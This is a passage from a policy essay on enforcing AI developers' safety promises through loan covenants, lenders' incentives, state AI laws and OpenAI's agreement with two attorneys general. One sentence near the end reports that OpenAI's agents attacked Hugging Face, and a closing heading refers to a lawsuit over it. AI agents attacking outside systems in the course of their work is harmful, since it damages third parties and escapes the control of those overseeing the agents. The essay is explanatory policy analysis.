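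Suppose, using invented numbers, that a founder with no savings needs $85 million from an investor to start a company. The investor will receive all the money the company makes. The founder gets the satisfaction of running it, worth $30 million to the founder. Good and bad times are equally likely, and once the founder and investor know which has arrived, someone must choose whether to continue or sell.

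| | If the company continues | If they sell it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good times | $100 million, plus the founder's $30 million | $110 million |
| Bad times | $40 million, plus the founder's $30 million | $80 million |

For the founder and investor combined, it is better to continue in good times and sell in bad times. If the founder always had control, the investor would have to pay the founder $30 million to agree to a sale in bad times. The investor would then get only $75 million on average and wouldn't put up the $85 million. If the investor always had control, the investor would sell even in good times, and the founder would have no money to pay the investor not to. If control passes to the investor only in bad times, the investor gets $90 million on average and funds the company, and they make the better choice in both cases.

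A loan contract can't fully describe "bad times", but it can specify a level of earnings. Earnings will sometimes be a misleading signal, so the party that gains control should look into the facts before acting. A covenant therefore serves mainly to trigger renegotiation. This makes the difficulty of measuring dangerous capabilities a somewhat less serious problem for a safety contract. A test score may be too crude to justify taking $7 billion from a developer, but good enough to justify requiring someone else to examine the model before its release.

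Renegotiation is very common, with or without a breach. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 loan agreements made between 1996 and 2005. Borrowers and lenders changed the amount, interest or length of 75% of the loans before they were due, and of more than 90% of those meant to last longer than a year. Roberts (2011), in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, found that the typical loan is renegotiated five times, or once every nine months. He argues that borrowers accept strict terms because they can renegotiate them later.

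Fewer than 18% of the renegotiations that Roberts and Sufi studied had any connection to a covenant violation or missed payment. Many came after the borrower's finances had improved or cheaper funding had become available elsewhere, when the borrower could get a larger loan or a lower rate by threatening to leave. An AI developer whose value doubled halfway through its loan could use the same threat to loosen its safety terms.

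Requiring every bank's consent might not prevent frequent renegotiation. Roberts and Sufi counted only changes to a loan's amount, interest and length. These changes often need unanimous approval, yet most borrowers got at least one. Requiring a unanimous vote to loosen capability thresholds, as proposed earlier, would therefore make loosening them slower and more expensive, but probably not rare.

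### Lenders and operating risk

The financial evidence closest to safety is about operating risk, the chance that something goes badly wrong in how a company runs its business. *Operating Risk and the Rights of Lenders to Control It* (Karolyi and Sedunov, 2017) mentions the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, after which BP reported a loss of $17.2 billion.

Karolyi and Sedunov built separate measures of operating risk for eleven industries, including airlines, mining, healthcare, and oil and gas, and compared companies that had narrowly broken a covenant with companies that had narrowly avoided breaking one. A violation reduced the chance of operating problems within a year by as much as 10%. The effect was larger when it was hard for outsiders to see how the borrower was doing, as it is with AI developers. Lenders with experience in actively managing companies were also more effective, as were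 lenders who could coordinate easily.

The effect of lenders' control could be larger than the study's estimate. A violation also makes borrowing more expensive, which can tempt managers to take bigger risks, and the estimate combines both effects.

The comparison with AI safety is still loose. Karolyi and Sedunov's other example of an operating loss is a mining company hurt by falling metal prices and a difficult acquisition, so a fall in operating risk needn't mean fewer accidents. The oil spill also cost BP itself a great deal, which gave its lenders a reason to care. We can't tell from the study whether lenders reduce risks that mostly threaten other people.

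### Fewer covenants and fewer breaches

*Losing Control?* (Griffin, Nini and Smith, 2023) found that the share of American public companies reporting a covenant violation each year fell by roughly 70% between 1997 and 2019. The share peaked at 18% in the 2001 recession and levelled off at around 5% from 2012. Loans had become looser. The average number of financial covenants per loan fell from about 2.75 in the late 1990s to just over 1.5 by 2016, and even the tightest covenant gave the borrower about three times as much room before a violation. *Do Lenders Still Monitor?* (Tung, 2022) describes a parallel rise in riskier lending, from about $550 billion of outstanding loans in 2010 to $1.2 trillion in 2019, with more of it lacking maintenance tests.

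Griffin and colleagues compare a covenant to a medical test, which can miss a sick patient or alarm a healthy one. They checked how lenders settled each new violation and counted it as a false alarm if the lenders waived it without raising the interest rate, cutting the loan, demanding repayment, or forcing the company to sell assets or raise capital. Just over half of the violations were false alarms by this measure.

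*Lender Forbearance* (Bird, Ertan and colleagues, 2022) also found that lenders infrequently enforce covenants after a breach. Griffin and colleagues report its estimate of the enforcement rate as 11%, but warn that data errors may have led the study to count breaches that never happened.

Fewer false alarms accounted for 61% of the fall in violations, and fewer distressed companies accounted for another 25%. The remaining 14% is more worrying, because it came from covenants missing more of the distressed borrowers. Covenants caught over 70% of them in the earlier years but only about half after the financial crisis. When a company went bankrupt without first breaking a covenant, its creditors recovered 7 to 11 percentage points less of their money. Looser covenants may not explain the whole gap, since a company that collapses suddenly might leave less to recover anyway.

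Whether looser covenants are a good trade depends on how much a false alarm costs compared with a miss. Suppose that 5 out of 100 borrowers are in trouble. A tight covenant catches four of them but is also breached by ten healthy borrowers, while a loose one catches three and is breached by one healthy borrower. If a false alarm costs $1 million and a miss costs $5 million, the errors cost $15 million under the tight covenant and $11 million under the loose one. If a miss costs $100 million instead, the errors cost $110 million under the tight covenant and $201 million under the loose one.

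Failing to catch a dangerous AI model could cause enormous harm, so a safety threshold should be tight, even if it produces many false alarms. But lenders and borrowers choose covenants to limit their own losses. If most of the harm from a missed model falls on the public, they will probably choose a threshold that is too loose.

Hwang, Nili and McClane (2024), in *The Lost Promise of Private Ordering*, are more pessimistic about what contracts between companies and investors can achieve without new law. They collected 7,638 loan agreements from 2011 to 2021 and interviewed corporate loan lawyers. Financial covenants were disappearing, as were governance covenants, such as those that might let lenders engage with the borrower's board. They attribute this to regulation, the structure of the loan industry and the growth of lending outside banks.

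Safety covenants would be more like these governance terms than like a debt ratio, so the decline suggests that lenders may not add safety terms unprompted. It is much weaker evidence about whether such terms would work in a loan that had them.

Hwang and colleagues also criticise the data behind much of the earlier research. For many types of covenant, the commercial database Dealscan has no information on at least 90% of loans over $100 million since 2011. Newer work uses the companies' own filings. In *CovenantAI*, Saunders, Steffen and Verhoff (2025) trained a language model on hand-labelled passages, then used it to find violations at 11,851 companies between 1996 and 2022. The model sorts cases by severity, from loans that the parties amended before any breach to violations still unresolved after two quarters.

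Saunders and colleagues found the same long decline, but also a jump to nearly 20% during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many companies can evidently still violate looser covenants in a crisis. The most severe violations were rare, at about 1% by the end of the period, and companies with more severe violations cut their debt more.

The researchers also checked 102 cases in which their model disagreed with older datasets. Their model was right in 79% of them, compared with 45% for one of the older datasets. The cases were chosen because they were disagreements, so neither figure is an overall accuracy rate.

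Older methods sometimes led to opposite conclusions about how violations affect companies. This casts some doubt on Chava and Roberts, who identified violations by comparing companies' accounts with the limits in Dealscan. They argue that mistakes in spotting violations would most likely make the effect look smaller than it is. This argument is reasonable if the mistakes are random, but less so if they are more common among certain kinds of company.

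### From repayment to safety

The lenders in these studies gained power when a company's finances got worse, and they used it to protect their repayment. But a developer that releases a dangerous model may be doing very well financially. The studies don't test whether lenders would try to stop something that makes the borrower richer.

The studies also mostly measure investment, debt and profits. Spending less is usually the cautious choice for a company that might not repay its loan, but a developer under pressure to cut costs could cut its safety team before it cuts its next training run. Griffin and colleagues cite research showing that companies reduce research and development after covenant violations. A safety contract would have to protect safety spending explicitly.

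Whoever holds control can also use it to serve their own needs. In the 2008 financial crisis, lenders in worse financial health were more likely to use a violation to cut even a healthy borrower's credit, according to work that Griffin and colleagues cite. A promisee that understood the business might do less damage. Giometti, Guler and Pietrosanti found that banks specialising in a borrower's industry set looser covenants, and that their borrowers performed better and cut investment less after a violation. For AI, that favours a promisee with its own technical staff over a bank that has to hire them.

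Nearly 40% of the companies that Nini and colleagues studied broke a covenant at some point, and most survived, so lenders and borrowers knew what to expect from a violation. AI safety commitments may offer less chance to learn from small breaches, because there are only a few leading developers. The first release of a dangerous model could also do lasting harm, so the parties should work out how to respond before one happens.

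A safety contract could instead include some early tests that developers will fail fairly often, and make an outside examination the first consequence of failing. The round of tests that Anthropic finished three days late would have been a good occasion to practise such an examination.

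## Whether lenders would enforce safety promises

Lenders use their powers to get repaid, so whether they would act on a safety breach depends on how much the breach could cost them. On much of the debt tied to the leading developers, a breach would cost the lender very little.

### What Anthropic owes, and to whom

In September 2026, Anthropic was close to agreeing a $15 billion credit line with seventeen banks, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (2026). Anthropic asked the most active banks for about $1.25 billion each and the least active for $750 million or less. Morgan Stanley led the group, and Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Citi had large roles. These four banks were also the main underwriters of Anthropic's share sale.

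Other companies have borrowed far more on Anthropic's behalf. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, with Blackstone and several banks. The borrower, AI XPV Platform, was created for the deal and buys Google's AI chips to lease to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps design the chips and profits when more are in use, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Five data-centre projects have borrowed another $15.2 billion, with Google partly guaranteeing the rent.

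| Debt | Borrower | Who could lose money if Anthropic stopped paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank credit line, $15 billion | Anthropic | The banks, on whatever Anthropic has drawn |
| Chip financing, $34.5 billion | AI XPV Platform | Broadcom, up to $29 billion, and the investors in the $4.5 billion it doesn't support |
| Data-centre loans, $15.2 billion | Five groups of project companies | The projects' lenders, and Google if the company renting the sites also stops paying |
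| Broadcom's notes, up to $42 billion | Anthropic | Broadcom, or a financing partner it names |

Xu (2026), writing for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic had no debt on its own balance sheet at the end of June. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* had to trace the chip debt through four other companies' filings.

This arrangement makes it harder to attach a safety promise to the debt. A covenant in the chip loan would bind AI XPV Platform, which has no models to test. Anthropic makes its promises in the lease, so the safety terms would have to go there, with a clause letting the lenders enforce them.

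Most of the chip lenders would also have little reason to use such a clause. If Anthropic missed its lease payments for long enough, AI XPV Platform would sell the chips to repay the investors, according to Communications Today, and Broadcom would cover most of any shortfall on the $30 billion. Buyers of that debt included Apollo's insurance company, Athene, which wants safe, steady payments. Only the investors in the other $4.5 billion, about 13% of the total, depend mainly on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips. They get 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest part of the debt Broadcom supports.

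### Broadcom's notes and the "Breach Period"

The contracts that Anthropic filed with its October prospectus include a credit agreement and the agreement for Broadcom's notes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Anthropic can give Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later, instead of paying cash each quarter for leased chips. Interest is 9% a year on a note issued in normal conditions and 13% on one issued during a "Breach Period". Each quarter's interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash.

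A $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years at 9%, and to about $1.90 billion at 13%. The four-point increase is twice the default interest in SpaceX's loan. But a developer short of cash would hardly notice it at first, because the extra interest isn't due until the note is due.

The notes finance about a third of a $125.2 billion lease commitment. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports Anthropic's warning that certain "payment or performance defaults" could make much of that commitment due at once and limit its use of the notes to pay. In an equipment lease, performance usually means duties such as insuring the equipment and taking delivery of it. Failing to test a model wouldn't normally count as a default unless the contract said so, and none of the terms KSL describes concerns testing or releasing models.

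If a safety breach counted, Broadcom would have a much stronger threat than the banks would. Anthropic had $112.4 billion of cash at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO* (2026). It could use that cash to repay a $15 billion credit line, but not the full $125.2 billion.

Broadcom has financial reasons not to make that threat over safety. It expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027, and withdrawing a model could reduce Anthropic's need for chips. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, so their holder gains if a risky release makes the company more valuable, while an ordinary lender gets the same interest however well the release goes. Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financier create potential conflicts of interest.

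### Credit ratings and the other developers

In June, the rating agency KBRA rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade, which many insurers and pension funds require. According to Xu, KBRA had Anthropic's revenue, operating income and a forecast, but not its free cash flow, so it used a risk score instead of a full financial model. It also didn't have the detailed terms of Broadcom's notes.

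The investors may have known more than KBRA did. Still, if KBRA could rate a deal this large without cash-flow figures, a lender that wanted unredacted evaluations of dangerous capabilities would be asking for a lot by the market's standards.

A lower credit rating should give lenders more bargaining power, and Anthropic's may not rise soon. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) reported in November that fund managers expected a BB rating. Rao's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that bankers for both companies have pressed for investment-grade ratings. If the bankers succeed, both companies will have more lenders to choose from.

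OpenAI arranged a $4 billion credit line with a group of banks in October 2024, and suppliers such as CoreWeave have borrowed to build computing capacity for it. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone also plan to finance chips for OpenAI. xAI raised about $5 billion of debt in mid-2025, which SpaceX later paid off with its bridge loan. The *Bridge Loan Credit Agreement* is the clearest evidence of what banks ask of the owner of an AI developer, and it has no covenants on testing or releasing models.

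### What lawyers advise lenders to ask

Goulston & Storrs' advice in National Law Review covers more than the representations mentioned earlier. It suggests that lenders to AI companies consider:

- covenants to maintain reasonable AI governance, internal controls and risk policies
- reports of regulators' inquiries, lawsuits, significant data incidents and "material model failures"
- a check on whether the usual promise to obey the law adequately covers AI rules
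- an investigation, before lending, of how the borrower trains its models and how far it depends on other companies' data and tools

These terms could catch some safety problems. A developer whose governance had collapsed might break the first covenant before it released anything dangerous, and the firm describes such covenants as early warnings. But the warnings are of threats to repayment, such as operational disruption and damage to the borrower's reputation.

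Suppose testers find that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and managers release it anyway. If no customer complains and no regulator asks, the developer might argue that it has no "material model failure" to report, because the model worked exactly as its customers wanted. But if the same company had trained a harmless translation tool on stolen data, its lenders would want to know immediately, because a court might order it to stop selling the tool.

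### The case for lenders

Despite this, lenders have advantages as enforcers. They are parties to the contract, so they can act on a broken promise without first proving that it harmed them. They employ people who read certificates, negotiate waivers and notice missed deadlines. They also control financing, which developers need repeatedly. Anthropic's prospectus shows $900.9 billion of commitments up to 2045, according to Radar Digital. Broadcom and its partners want to finance about twenty times as much computing capacity as their first $35 billion will buy, according to figures in The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*.

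Lenders can ask for safety terms when they make a new loan and each time they pay out money under an existing one. The chip financing pays out in about sixteen stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. Lenders could require the evaluator's clean opinion, as in the hypothetical loan, before each stage.

But lenders may not want to use these powers, because a profitable release could make their loans safer. In an invented example, banks have lent a developer $15 billion and would lose $9 billion of it if the developer failed. Releasing a model without safeguards carries a 1% chance of a disaster that does $500 billion of harm and bankrupts the developer. It would also bring in enough revenue to cut the chance of an ordinary business failure from 4% to 2%.

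If the developer breaks its promise, the banks lose $90 million on average from the disaster but save $180 million from the lower chance of business failure. This leaves them $90 million better off, while the expected harm to everyone else is nearly $5 billion. If Anthropic had not drawn on its credit line, its banks would have even less at stake.

Even banks that expected to lose from the release might consent to it for a fee. In this example, without the extra revenue, a fee of a little over $90 million, or about 0.6% of the loan, would compensate them for the added risk. A developer that stood to gain $2 billion could easily pay it, and the public would get none of the money.

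Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects. Its banks have no such duty, so in this respect a safety covenant would rely on them to be more public-spirited than the borrower.

### Bargaining power and competition between banks

A developer that dislikes a safety covenant can look for another lender or use its own cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its financial commitments are large, but Radar Digital reports that only $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.

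Strong technology companies can get even financial covenants removed. AMD, which also makes AI chips, signed a credit agreement in 2026 that contains none, although it includes other promises. A bank willing to drop a limit on a borrower's debt ratio to win its business is unlikely to risk losing that business over a safety promise, such as a promise to run a virology test.

Some of Anthropic's banks had a further reason to be agreeable, because they hoped that joining the credit line would win them roles in the share sale, according to Outlook Business. At the 0.5% a year that CoreWeave paid on undrawn money, a $1.25 billion commitment would earn a bank about $6 million annually. If the bank could also earn, say, $50 million in fees from a record stock-market listing, it would be lending partly to win a role in that listing. Demanding a strict covenant could put that role at risk, and enforcing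 one later could put at risk the bank's role in any further share or bond sales the developer planned.

This competition is weaker for riskier debt. Banks are arranging another $60 billion of chip financing for Anthropic, including $18 billion of junior debt (which is repaid last), according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing Push* (2026). Junior lenders have the most reason to ask questions, and Anthropic has fewer alternatives if they refuse to lend. They could probably get some safety terms, but they might prefer a higher interest rate.

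The lender that negotiates the terms may no longer hold the loan when a breach occurs. A bank can sell its share to a buyer that has no interest in safety and no staff who understand it. Sales can also help enforcement. Aurelius, for example, bought Windstream bonds and then enforced a covenant that other bondholders had not. An investor who cared about safety could do the same, but would need enough votes to act and a borrower that couldn't simply repay the debt.

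### The danger of too much control

Lenders also have a legal reason to avoid close involvement in a borrower's business. If a lender effectively runs a borrower, a court may hold the lender liable for the borrower's debts or misconduct.

The agricultural company Cargill financed a grain elevator business in Minnesota, reviewed its operations, restricted its spending and kept recommending changes. When the business failed owing farmers about $2 million, the state's supreme court ruled in 1981 that Cargill had taken enough control to be liable for the debt. Cargill was also the business's main customer, so its position was closer to Broadcom's than to an ordinary bank's.

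Pollution law shows how the risk of liability can discourage lenders from supervising borrowers. In 1990 a federal appeals court suggested, in *United States v. Fleet Factors*, that a lender might have to pay for cleaning up toxic waste if it merely had the capacity to influence how the borrower handled it. A lender that read this literally would have avoided environmental covenants, because they provide that capacity. In 1996 Congress changed the law so that a lender is liable only if it actually participates in management, and expressly allowed lenders to include environmental promises in a loan and enforce them.

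AI lenders have no protection like the 1996 law. Refusing to waive a ban on a release is normal lending and probably wouldn't make a lender liable, but it would look much more like a manager if it chose the safeguards or told engineers how to retrain a model. The hypothetical loan reduces this risk by leaving technical judgements to the evaluator. A cautious bank might still prefer to know less about the borrower's safety problems, and such a law would remove a good excuse for not asking about them.

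### Sustainability-linked loans

Banks have already attached public goals to ordinary corporate loans. In a sustainability-linked loan, the interest rate depends on whether the borrower meets targets such as cutting its carbon emissions. In an early example from 2017, a group of banks led by ING gave the Dutch company Philips a €1 billion credit line whose interest rate depended on the company's sustainability rating.

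The rate usually moves by only 0.025 to 0.10 percentage points. On a $10 billion loan, a typical adjustment of 0.05 points is worth $5 million a year. Lenders can make a breach much more expensive when the promise matters to them. Under Broadcom's notes, a "Breach Period" raises the rate on new borrowing by four points, eighty times the typical adjustment.

Missing a target in a sustainability-linked loan usually isn't a default, so the lenders can't demand repayment or refuse further lending because of it. The borrower pays a slightly higher interest rate. The lenders may also stop calling the loan sustainability-linked, which could embarrass the borrower but doesn't affect its operations.

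The evidence on results is discouraging. In *ESG Lending*, Sehoon Kim and colleagues found that when borrowers disclosed little about these loans' terms, their sustainability scores tended to fall afterwards. The loans may not have caused the decline, but it is what one would expect if some companies mainly wanted the label. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, warned in 2023 of weak incentives, unambitious targets and conflicts of interest. Some bankers' pay depended partly on how many of these loans they arranged, which gave them a reason to accept easy targets.

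An AI version could easily repeat these mistakes. A developer might offer to publish a risk report every six months, which it had already promised to do, in return for an interest rate 0.05 percentage points lower. On a $10 billion loan, it would save $5 million a year without changing what it does, and its bank could advertise a "responsible AI loan".

AI safety commitments could copy some useful parts of these loans, including dated targets and an outside firm that verifies the results. But the loans are weak evidence that banks would enforce a ban on releasing a model. They show that banks will include a public goal in a contract when missing it costs the borrower almost nothing.

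### The Equator Principles

Project lending is a stronger precedent. In 2003, ten banks adopted the Equator Principles, a set of rules for managing the social and environmental risks of large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. More than 120 financial institutions have since joined. The banks took much of the technical content from the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private investment arm, so they didn't have to write their own standards on resettlement or toxic waste.

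A bank first sorts a project by its likely harm. For the riskiest projects, the borrower must assess the effects, consult the people affected, and write a plan to limit the damage. An independent consultant reviews this work for the lenders. The borrower then promises in the loan contract to follow the plan and report regularly. If the borrower breaks that promise, the bank works with it to fix the breach. If the borrower doesn't comply within an agreed period, the bank may use its remedies, including declaring a default.

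This arrangement is close to the hypothetical AI loan, and it shows that commercial banks will accept covenants that mainly protect outsiders. Competition is also less of a problem, because a borrower that objects to one signatory's terms will be offered similar terms by the others. The banks' lack of expertise matters less too, since they can hire a consultant and rely on an outside standard.

The Dakota Access Pipeline tested whether banks would enforce their own environmental and social standards. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe opposed the oil pipeline because it would pass under the lake that supplied the tribe's water. Many of the banks that made the $2.5 billion construction loan had adopted the Equator Principles, a set of such standards for project lending. The lenders commissioned a review of how the project had dealt with the tribe, and in early 2017 ING, BNP Paribas and the Norwegian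 bank DNB sold their shares of the loan. The pipeline opened that June.

After those three banks sold, the project still had its money, and the remaining lenders were presumably less troubled by the complaints. The tribe couldn't demand a default, because the principles give outsiders no rights. It had some influence over banks that cared about their reputation, and the signatories later strengthened their rules on consulting Indigenous peoples. An AI developer's critics might achieve something similar, though probably too late to stop a particular release.

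Project lenders also have advantages that a bank lending to Anthropic doesn't. The builder of a half-built dam needs the next loan payment and can't move the dam elsewhere, while a rich AI developer can pay for its own training run. The closest AI equivalent is the staged financing of chips and data centres. Some data-centre loans could already fall under the Equator Principles, but the banks would assess things like water, noise and power supply, and normally not the models running inside.

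### When a safety failure would threaten repayment

Lenders would have their own reason to enforce a safety promise if breaking it could leave the developer unable to pay its debts. This would most likely happen through a very large legal claim or a regulator's order that cuts off revenue.

For a **legal claim**, the size of the developer matters as much as the size of the harm. A $1 billion judgment could destroy a small company, but Anthropic could pay it from cash and its lenders would lose nothing. A $300 billion judgment could cause losses for lenders, but those with collateral would usually be repaid from it before the victims got anything, so they would worry less than unsecured lenders. The chip investors would be safer still, because they could rely on equipment in a separate company and mostly on Broadcom as well.

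Lenders have less reason to worry about a harm if the developer's insurance covers it. If the policy excludes harm from AI, or covers only the first $500 million, the developer must pay the rest. Lenders normally require borrowers to carry insurance, so they could easily start by asking what the policy excludes. A large gap in coverage would give them a financial reason to ask about evaluations.

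A regulator's order could affect lenders much sooner than a court judgment. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion by the end of July, according to Outlook Business. If half of that came from one model, an order to withdraw it would cut revenue by about $2.7 billion a month. Lenders would then have good reason to check the model's safeguards before release.

Fines would need to be much larger than some current ones to have that effect. California's Senate Bill 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $65 billion of annual revenue takes in about every eight minutes. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or about $2 billion for that company. A bank would notice a fine that large, but it still wouldn't threaten repayment by a company with $112 billion in cash. The European Commission's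 power to restrict or withdraw a model probably matters more to lenders than the fine.

A loan agreement could make a regulator's final order to withdraw a model an event of default. The banks wouldn't have to judge the science themselves, and they would have a reason to look at test results before the regulator acted. They would still have little reason to act on a danger they expected the regulator to miss.

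## Others who could hold the promise

A bank can enforce a loan covenant because the borrower made the promise to the bank in a contract. Governments, investors, customers, the public and rival developers may have better reasons than a bank to care about safety, but most of them have no contract in which a developer makes safety commitments.

### What turns a pledge into a contract

A contract needs a promisee, and a policy on a website is addressed to nobody in particular. A contract usually also needs consideration, meaning something the promisee gives in exchange, such as a bank's $10 billion loan. The public gave Anthropic nothing for its promise to pause. Consideration can be small, because courts don't generally ask whether an exchange was fair. A government institute could offer a few weeks on its secure computers or a briefing on classified threats. In England, a developer could instead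 sign a deed, a formal document that binds it without any exchange.

The terms have to be definite enough for a court to tell whether the developer broke them. A promise not to release a model that scores above 50% on a named test would probably qualify. xAI's statement that it "may utilize" certain thresholds would not, because xAI could use the thresholds or ignore them and be consistent with the statement either way.

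The developer also can't keep an unlimited right to change its mind. If a dealer promises to sell someone a car in June "unless we decide otherwise", it has promised nothing, and lawyers call this an illusory promise. A right to amend is acceptable if the contract limits it, for example by requiring sixty days' notice and keeping the old terms for models already in training. Anthropic's policy has no such limit, because a new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it.

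People who relied on a pledge may have a claim even without a contract. American courts can enforce a promise if the company should have expected people to act on it, they did act on it, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job because of Anthropic's pause commitment could try this argument. Anthropic would answer, as Karnofsky does, that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Its staff's public assurances that the policy was binding would help the researcher. Even if the researcher won, a court would be more likely to award lost pay than to order a pause.

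### Suing on someone else's contract

In the 1850s a man named Holly owed Lawrence $300. Holly lent that amount to Fox, who promised to pay it to Lawrence but didn't. New York's highest court decided in 1859 that Lawrence could sue Fox, although Lawrence had taken no part in the agreement.

When someone outside a contract sues to enforce a promise in it, American courts now generally ask whether the parties meant to give that person a right to enforce it. Someone who would merely benefit if the borrower kept the promise can't sue. English law has allowed similar claims since 1999, most clearly where the contract states that the outsider may enforce it. Credit agreements usually state that outsiders may not, so people harmed by a dangerous model couldn't enforce the developer's covenants to its banks.

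Courts are especially reluctant to let outsiders enforce government contracts, since almost anyone might benefit from one. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that health clinics couldn't sue drug companies under the companies' pricing agreement with the federal government, even though the companies had allegedly overcharged the clinics.

The hypothetical $10 billion loan could avoid this problem by naming a public trustee, such as a charity with technical staff, and giving it the right to enforce the safety covenants. The contract should also prevent the banks and the developer from removing that right. By default, they can usually change an outsider's rights until the outsider has accepted them, relied on them or sued, so the banks could give up the public's protection in return for a waiver fee.

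### Laws that make developers follow their own frameworks

A legislature can make a pledge binding even when nothing is given in exchange for it. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Normally every three months, they must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models in internal use.

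The law's ban on false statements resembles a representation with a generous qualifier. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but it isn't liable for a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A false statement based on a careful evaluation that missed a dangerous capability would therefore be lawful.

Only the attorney general can sue developers for these violations, for at most $1 million per violation. According to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026), the watchdog group The Midas Project argued in September 2026 that OpenAI might have broken the law by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on the loss of control over AI. The group could publicise the problem but had no right to sue.

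A lender would object most to the rule on amendments. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within thirty days, but it doesn't need anyone's consent. It can also keep its more detailed promises in a separate voluntary document, as Anthropic does.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator, which already supervises banks and insurers.

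The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI looks more like a contract, because companies choose whether to sign it. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A signatory gets a simpler way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which also binds companies that don't sign. In return, it must give the European Commission's AI Office its framework and a report on each covered model. It must also notify the office of any theft of model weights within five days. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

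Overlapping promises can weaken one another if compliance with one excuses a breach of another. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) urged California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed a parallel framework like the EU's or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. This would have reduced paperwork, but a lenient federal agency could have excused a developer from California's requirements. A year later, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its requests included shutdown controls and independent audits.

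### Who should write the standards

These laws leave developers to write much of their own frameworks. Dean Ball, a commentator on AI policy, has said this is arguably a strength of California's law. Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so people who understand it should lead. A statute that named a particular test would have the same weakness as a fixed number in a covenant.

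Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but objects to leaving the job to the companies subject to them. In American accounting, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert nonprofit, writes the rules under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes and licenses competing private bodies to work out how developers should achieve them.

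Gallagher's reply addresses Ball's main concern, because an expert body can update a test much faster than a legislature can amend a law. But nobody has created that body yet. Private regulators that compete for developers' business might also compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The government would need to monitor the results and be willing to withdraw a licence.

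The promises California holds may also not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose that federal law require safety frameworks. Congress could in effect waive California's rules without the state's consent.

### OpenAI's bargain with two attorneys general

The closest thing to a negotiated safety covenant came from OpenAI's corporate restructuring. OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the charity would still control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to stop it. They agreed not to object in return for a set of promises, which OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office recorded in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

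Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, counts 20 concessions across the two states' documents. The most important, in its view, is that directors of the new corporation may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. A safety committee of the charity's board can halt a release.

The terms also include some of the monitoring tools that lenders use. Directors of the charity meet the attorneys general's staff twice a year, and senior people from the corporation meet them every quarter, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. The charity must give 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its governance rights. The attorneys general reserved the right to go to court in a dispute.

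One promise required the charity to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not also sit on the corporation's board, including the head of the safety committee, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI met this requirement about six weeks early by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, objects that nine of the charity's eleven directors still sit on both boards. OpenAI kept its promise as written, so this is a complaint about the terms the attorneys general accepted.

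Their bargaining position has weakened since the restructuring, as a bank's does once the borrower has drawn the whole loan. Beforehand, they could refuse to agree to it. Now they would have to ask a court to enforce the terms or perhaps undo a deal on which many new investors have relied. Like acceleration, undoing the deal would do so much damage that they might never attempt it. A better design would have required their approval again at some later steps, for example before OpenAI could sell shares to the public.

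The public can't enforce this agreement either. As OpenAI prepared for a share sale, members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit it, according to the Economic Security Project. They had no contractual right to make him do so.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

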